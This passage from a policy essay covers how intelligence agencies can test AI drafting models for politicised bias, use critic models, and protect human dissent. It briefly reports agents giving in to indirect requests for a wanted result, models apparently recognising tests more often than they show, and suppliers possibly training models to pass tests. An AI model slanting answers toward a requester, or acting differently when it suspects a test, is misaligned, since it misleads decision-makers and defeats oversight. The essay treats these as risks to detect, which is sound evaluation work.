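A model can give the same answer to all three requests and still be wrong. If its standing instructions are to trust officers in the field, or the files contain only reports that policymakers welcome, every run will be biased in the same way. The testers therefore need some questions with known answers. Famous cases are unsuitable because the answers, such as that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets, will be in the model's training data. Invented cases and old cases that remain secret are better.

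Counting "yes" and "no" answers also misses omitted evidence and changes in wording and confidence, which account for much of the politicisation in the historical record. Graders can record these too. Allen and Peterson removed signs of which request had produced each answer, then had a model extract 18 details from it, including the methods used. A person checked 46 of the answers and agreed with the model about 95% of the time on whether the answer reported a statistically significant effect. Judging whether a paragraph sounds too confident is harder, so people should probably check more of those grades.

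The requests in the test may also differ from those officials make. Some coding agents refused blunt demands for a significant result but complied with less direct ones, so tests should include hints, job titles and long conversations, preferably modelled on the agency's own logs. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Graves describes research in which Anthropic translated the internal activity of two Claude models into words. The translations suggested that the models had recognised tests more often than their written answers showed. Testers can reduce this risk by hiding test questions among ordinary work.

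An agency should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, its tuning, its standing instructions or the files it searches. Even a small update can matter, and newer models in Allen and Peterson's experiment tended to be less steady than older ones. Graves compares rechecking a model to the periodic reinvestigation of officers who hold a security clearance. She would also recheck a model when a developer discovers a new kind of failure or when the agency gives the model different work. If a supplier hosts the model and can alter it without notice, a monthly test would be sensible. The agency should keep some test questions secret from the supplier, who might otherwise train the model to pass.

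For an important assessment, testers can run the model on the real question and evidence, then tell the reader what they found. A warning that the conclusion changed when testers changed the stated policy preference is more useful than a certificate from last year. The conditions for an independent red team also apply to these tests, so an official who wants a slanted paper should not write the test requests or decide whether anyone sees the results.

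### A second model as critic

An agency could also have one model criticise another's draft. This takes little enough effort to do for every paper, and the critic can search thousands of reports for evidence missing from the draft. The critic is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft.

Suppose a model drafts 100 judgements and gets 20 wrong. A critic whose errors are unrelated to the drafter's catches 70% of these mistakes, which leaves six. Now suppose that the two models share a blind spot covering half of the mistakes. The critic misses all ten of those and catches seven of the other ten, leaving 13. If it also objects to a fifth of the 80 sound judgements, it will raise 16 false objections in either case:

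| | Mistakes caught | Mistakes left | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with unrelated errors | 14 | 6 | 47% |
| Critic with a shared blind spot | 7 | 13 | 30% |

Most models are trained on overlapping text with similar methods, including human ratings that can reward agreement. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, random errors would match a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying the critic model from another supplier therefore helps, but probably less than an agency hopes.

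A model may also rate its own work too generously. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models tended to score their own text above other text that people considered equally good. The critic should therefore at least be a different model from the drafter, and it should not see the request given to the drafter, which may reveal the answer the requester wants.

The agency might try to correct for a lenient critic by telling it to be harsh. In Balani and Panda's experiment, demanding harsh criticism led their model to reject a real effect in 29 of 30 responses.

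To test whether an AI critic objects to whatever it is given, the agency can give it a draft and then a second version that reaches the opposite conclusion from the same reports. If it rejects both, analysts can't use its objections to tell which is right. The agency should also have it review some papers known to be sound, so that readers learn how often it objects to those. Asking it to list the evidence against a judgement, with sources, is safer than asking for a verdict, because an analyst can check each item.

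A model critic cannot meet the conditions for independence by itself, because someone has to choose it, write its instructions, give it access to the files and decide who receives its objections. It is most useful to a human team that controls those choices, especially if a team member already doubts the draft.

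## Dissent channels and protection for analysts

A challenge is most useful when it comes from someone who really disagrees, but an analyst who disagrees needs a way to record her dissent and some protection if she uses it. American analysts have four official channels for dissent, and they can also resign.

| Channel | Who may use it | Who hears the objection | What the listener can do | What protects the objector |
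|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written dissent in a joint estimate | An agency, not an individual | Everyone who reads the estimate | Take it into account; the main judgement stands | Her agency's backing |
| Analytic ombudsman | Analysts in the agency or office the ombudsman serves | An official of that same agency or office | Mediate, inquire and recommend | Mostly the ombudsman's discretion |
| Inspector general | Employees and contractors | A watchdog who also reports to Congress | Investigate and recommend | A legal ban on reprisals |
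| Protected disclosure to Congress | Employees and contractors with a serious complaint | The two intelligence committees | Hold hearings, demand documents, withhold money | The same ban, if she follows the required route |
| Resignation | Anyone | The public, if she speaks out | Nothing formal | Nothing, and her duty of secrecy continues |

None of these listeners can order the authors to change a judgement. This limit is sensible because an ombudsman who could rewrite assessments would be one more person able to slant them.

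Only agencies can add a dissent to a National Intelligence Estimate, so an analyst who disagrees must first persuade her own agency. Sam Adams failed to do this in 1967. Once the CIA had accepted terms close to the military's, no agency remained to dissent in support of his higher count of communist forces. By contrast, Yosef Kuperwasser, who once ran the research division of Israeli military intelligence, wrote in 2007 that an analyst there could dissent on her own, by writing a "different opinion" memo criticising her department's conclusions.

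In September 2002 Brian Jones, who led the experts on chemical and biological weapons in Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, complained in writing to his managers that the government's dossier on Iraq was too certain about chemical weapons. They rejected his objection, saying that a report he was not allowed to see had settled the matter. MI6 later withdrew that report, and Lord Butler concluded that Jones's experts should have seen it.

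Andrew Wilkie, an analyst at Australia's Office of National Assessments, resigned in March 2003 and publicly disputed the case for war. He got a lot of attention, but the government replied that he had worked mainly on other subjects, and Australian forces joined the invasion the following week. An analyst who resigns also loses access to new evidence, and her successor may be more willing to agree.

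### What the 2004 act requires

The U.S. Congress tried to make disagreement a normal part of analysis through the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. Section 1017 requires the director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis, or red-teaming. But agencies have to do this only "as appropriate", and nobody is required to read the result.

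Section 1019, on analytic integrity, requires the director to name a person or office to ensure that finished assessments are objective, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. This reviewer may not help to write any particular assessment. Each year the reviewer chooses some subjects and examines papers on them in detail, checking, for example, whether the papers describe their sources properly and separate evidence from assumptions. The reviewer may recommend improvements, but the act does not give the reviewer power to correct or withdraw a paper.

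Section 1020 of the 2004 act creates an ombudsman who can advise analysts, arbitrate disputes and open inquiries into suspected politicisation, but it covers only analysts in the director's own office. Under the U.S. Code's *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity*, any CIA employee can complain to that agency's separate ombudsman. Neither the 2004 act's ombudsman nor its reviewer has special protection against dismissal. Curlee calls the ombudsman in the director's office "a complaint box held by the perpetrator", because the ombudsman reports to the people who may be applying the pressure.

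In December 2025, Congress abolished its yearly briefing on the section 1019 reviews, according to the amendments listed in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*. It also added a yearly survey on objectivity across all the agencies, but did not require anyone to send it the results. The CIA's survey does go to Congress, according to Al Jazeera. Under a 2022 law, the director must also report to Congress each February on complaints to the ombudsmen and list the papers involved. That law expires in December 2027, so the February 2027 report will be the last unless Congress renews the law.

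### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

The most famous American dissent came from the State Department's small intelligence office, the Bureau of Intelligence and Research, in the October 2002 estimate on Iraq. The bureau accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them. But it saw no compelling case that he had restarted a full programme, and it declined to predict when he might have a bomb. It also thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were probably for artillery rockets.

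Inspectors later found that the bureau had been right about the tubes and to doubt that the nuclear programme had restarted. But it had wrongly joined the other agencies in judging that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

The opening paragraph of the estimate's key judgements referred readers to the bureau's dissent, which was in a box at the end of that summary, after several pages of the majority's findings. The bureau's warning that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" was much harder to find, on page 84 in an annex. President Bush nevertheless repeated the uranium claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003, attributing it to the British government.

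Few of the people making the decision read as far as page 84. A White House official told reporters in July 2003 that neither Bush nor Condoleezza Rice had read the whole estimate. In 2004 the Washington Post quoted congressional aides as saying that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary. The public could read even less. Curlee writes that the dissents stayed classified, which is nearly right. The version published before the vote mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, but it did not name their agencies and left out the bureau's wider dissent, which the government released in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

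A more prominent dissent might not have changed the policy. According to the journalist Murray Waas, Bush had received a one-page summary that mentioned the disagreement over the tubes. Dick Cheney had already publicly committed the administration. Even if the bureau's dissent had been accepted in full, every agency still agreed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was enough for many supporters of the war.

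The same bureau had more influence when it could object to a text before anyone used it. In early 2003 its analysts reviewed a draft of Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations and marked 38 claims as weak or unsubstantiated. According to the Senate intelligence committee, the speech's drafters removed or altered 28 of them. Powell kept the claim about the tubes, though he acknowledged that some experts disagreed. He had a personal reason to listen, since he would have to defend the speech in public. The dissenters' careers do not seem to have suffered. Thomas Fingar, the bureau's deputy head in 2002, took charge of analysis at the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2005.

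### The channels in December 2026

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is responsible for the ombudsman and the reviews that the 2004 act requires. Trent Maul leads analysis in Clayton's office. Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) reported in October that Maul's powers were growing, but the office's relations with the CIA and the White House remained tense after Tulsi Gabbard's time as director. Maul could use greater powers either to defend unwelcome papers or to stop them.

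Before the Senate confirmed him in October 2025 as inspector general for all the intelligence agencies, Christopher Fox was a senior adviser to Gabbard, whose office he now oversees, according to ODNI's *Inspector General*. In May 2025, Gabbard placed another of her advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the inspector general's office, and he continued to report to her, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Whistleblower Aid (2026), a legal group that represents a complainant.

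Mark Greenblatt, in *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*, called it deeply problematic to put people with evident political loyalties in such an office. Greenblatt has a stake in the question, because Trump dismissed him as the Interior Department's inspector general in January 2025. By June 2026 Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Who watches the watchdogs?*

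Whistleblower Aid's client, who works in intelligence, had made a complaint about Gabbard herself. The complainant alleged that someone had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. According to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*, the report concerned an intercepted call in which two foreigners discussed a person close to Trump. The complainant's lawyer said Gabbard had taken a paper copy to the White House chief of staff and told the National Security Agency to send the details only to her.

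An inspector general has 14 days to decide whether such a complaint is urgent and appears credible. In June 2025, Tamara Johnson, then the acting inspector general, decided that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second. The complainant could still go to Congress, but only after getting instructions from Gabbard's office on how to send classified material safely. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reported that the inspector general's office asked for these instructions at least monthly. Fox hand-delivered the complaint to congressional leaders on 2 February 2026, 257 days after the complainant filed it.

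Fox blamed the delay on complicated classification, a 43-day government shutdown and slow confirmation of senior officials. Gabbard told him in December that she had not known about the problem. The complaint may have been weak. In CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*, Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee, agreed that it was not credible. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, replied that he could not judge because of the heavy redactions. Even if the complaint was baseless, the office it accused controlled the complainant's route to Congress.

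Fox thinks career officials who protect their agencies are the main obstacle to oversight. His *Statement for the Record* (Fox, 2026) to the House intelligence committee describes an urgent complaint from January 2026. Fox asked another agency's inspector general for related records, and that office replied that it knew of none, although it had begun its own review of the matter eight days earlier. When the 14-day deadline arrived, Fox was not confident he had the evidence he needed.

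By law, Fox can see any record he needs, whatever its classification. But according to the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026), his staff have no technical means of opening most files outside the director's office. They must ask the agencies for them, sometimes through the people under investigation.

Employees still bring complaints to his office. Its hotline opened 318 complaints in the six months to March 2026, slightly more than in earlier periods. Over five years the office also received 52 complaints that employees considered urgent. These figures cover every kind of wrongdoing, so they do not show how often analysts complained about slanted assessments. The law also does not treat differences of opinion about public policy as urgent complaints. An analyst therefore has to show that someone broke a rule, hid something or abused a position, which is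 difficult if her only evidence is that a draft became more optimistic overnight.

The director must send the inspector general's report to Congress within 30 days and may add comments. But Banco and Landay found that Gabbard's office twice briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to lawmakers, first after the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and then after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking.

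### Why losing a clearance defeats other protections

American whistleblower law protects people who report wrongdoing, but it gives much less protection to an analyst who writes an unwelcome assessment, because she has not reported any wrongdoing. Michael Collins lost his post at the National Intelligence Council after defending a judgement, which is a normal part of an analyst's job.

An analyst who files a complaint can still lose her security clearance. The law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance as a reprisal and lets her appeal to a panel, but Curlee points out that the head of the agency can ignore the panel's findings. Since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, courts have generally declined to review whether someone deserves a clearance.

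An analyst who loses her clearance cannot open the files she works on. Her agency can then remove her for being unable to do her job, without mentioning her complaint. She also loses access to the drafts and emails that might have proved her complaint.

### Curlee's reforms and the case against them

Curlee wants Congress to write the analytic standards into law. An agency would have to give written reasons, tell the intelligence committees and preserve any dissents if it withdrew or substantially revised a report, as the CIA did with 19 reports in February 2026. The ombudsman would report directly to those committees and have an inspector general's protections, including advance written notice of removal. If a director removed the Council's chair or a national intelligence officer, Congress would get written notice and an independent review by the ombudsman.

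She would make the clearance appeal panel's findings binding, and ban revocations that punish protected activity or strip former officials of their clearances in bulk. She would also require published intelligence documents to show their date and the office that wrote them. She wants a public inquiry like the Senate's Church Committee, which investigated intelligence abuses in 1975. Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has also called for changes in the law, telling The Washington Times (2026) that "black-letter reform is really the key".

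One objection is that these protections would also shield analysts who slant their work. Gabbard's spokesperson, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, said she had moved the National Intelligence Council to her own building "to end the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community". On this view, voters choose a president to direct the agencies, and he can't do so if biased officials are almost impossible to remove. A clearance is also a judgement about future risk. A director who reasonably distrusts someone may not have enough evidence to convince a panel, and wrongly keeping that person could expose an agent.

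This objection has some force against a binding panel. Congress could address much of it by letting the panel decide only whether a revocation was a reprisal, and leaving other security judgements to the agency. The objection is weaker against Curlee's other proposals, most of which require reasons and notice. A director could still dismiss an analyst for bad work, but would have to identify what was wrong with the work.

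The protections would also help analysts whose dissent suits Trump. In 2016, John Brennan overruled CIA specialists about the Steele dossier. If they had been able to attach a dissent, readers would have seen it in January 2017, and the Trump administration would have had better evidence for its complaint. Curlee concedes a more basic weakness in the protections, that perhaps no statute can restrain an administration willing to bend the law.

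### Dissent when a machine writes the first draft

Firing an analyst cannot intimidate a language model into changing its next draft, but the model also cannot complain to an ombudsman or testify about what an official asked for. If a model gives unwelcome answers, an agency can replace it without publicly dismissing anyone or leaving a former employee who might talk to reporters. Complaints about a machine-generated assessment therefore have to come from people.

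An agency could require a named analyst to sign each machine-generated assessment. Congress and inspectors would then have a witness, and the analyst would have a reason to read the draft carefully. But her signature would mainly give the agency someone to blame unless she has time to check the draft and the right to refuse to sign it. An analyst who signs five long drafts a day cannot have checked them. If she refuses, managers should not be able to give the draft to someone more compliant without recording her refusal.

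A right to attach a human dissent would help the reader more, because the objection would arrive before the decision. The experience of 2002 suggests that the dissent should appear beside the judgement it disputes, including in any summary and any published version. Individual analysts should have this right, unlike in joint estimates, because there may be no rival agency to object when one model drafts papers for several agencies. Some analysts would dissent too often, so it would be sensible to limit each dissent to a few sentences and require it to cite evidence.

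Preserving earlier drafts helps investigators, but the earliest draft now comes from the model and contains no human opinion. An agency could fix this by having analysts write down their own judgement in a few lines before opening the model's draft, which would also reduce anchoring. Over time, these notes could show whether the model's answers match the government's preferences more often than the analysts' do. If the two differed in 30 papers, and the government would prefer the model's answer in 15 and the analyst's in the other 15, the notes would show no such tendency.

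| Whose answer the government would prefer | Papers | Final version follows the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's | 15 | 13 |
| The analyst's | 15 | 4 |

If the final choices were unrelated to the government's preference, a gap this large in either direction would occur only about once in 400 times. The machine might still have had better evidence in the first group, so an investigator would have to read the papers. Analysts might also censor these notes if their managers could see them, so the notes should go straight to a reviewer outside the office.

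Overseers would also need the logs of what people asked the model. Fox has asked Congress for explicit power to inspect every system, with no exception for "novel technologies", and inspecting these logs would be a good use of that power. At present his staff would usually have to request them from the agency whose conduct was in question. Congress has shown some interest, since his office's earlier work on AI contributed to several provisions in the intelligence law for 2026. Investigators could find pressure in the logs that no analyst saw, but they would probably read them months after the decision.

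If an agency could adopt only one of these arrangements, the attached dissent would be the best choice for assessments that an analyst handles, because it can reach the official in time. When an official gets answers directly from a model, no analyst is there to dissent or sign, so only the logs would help.
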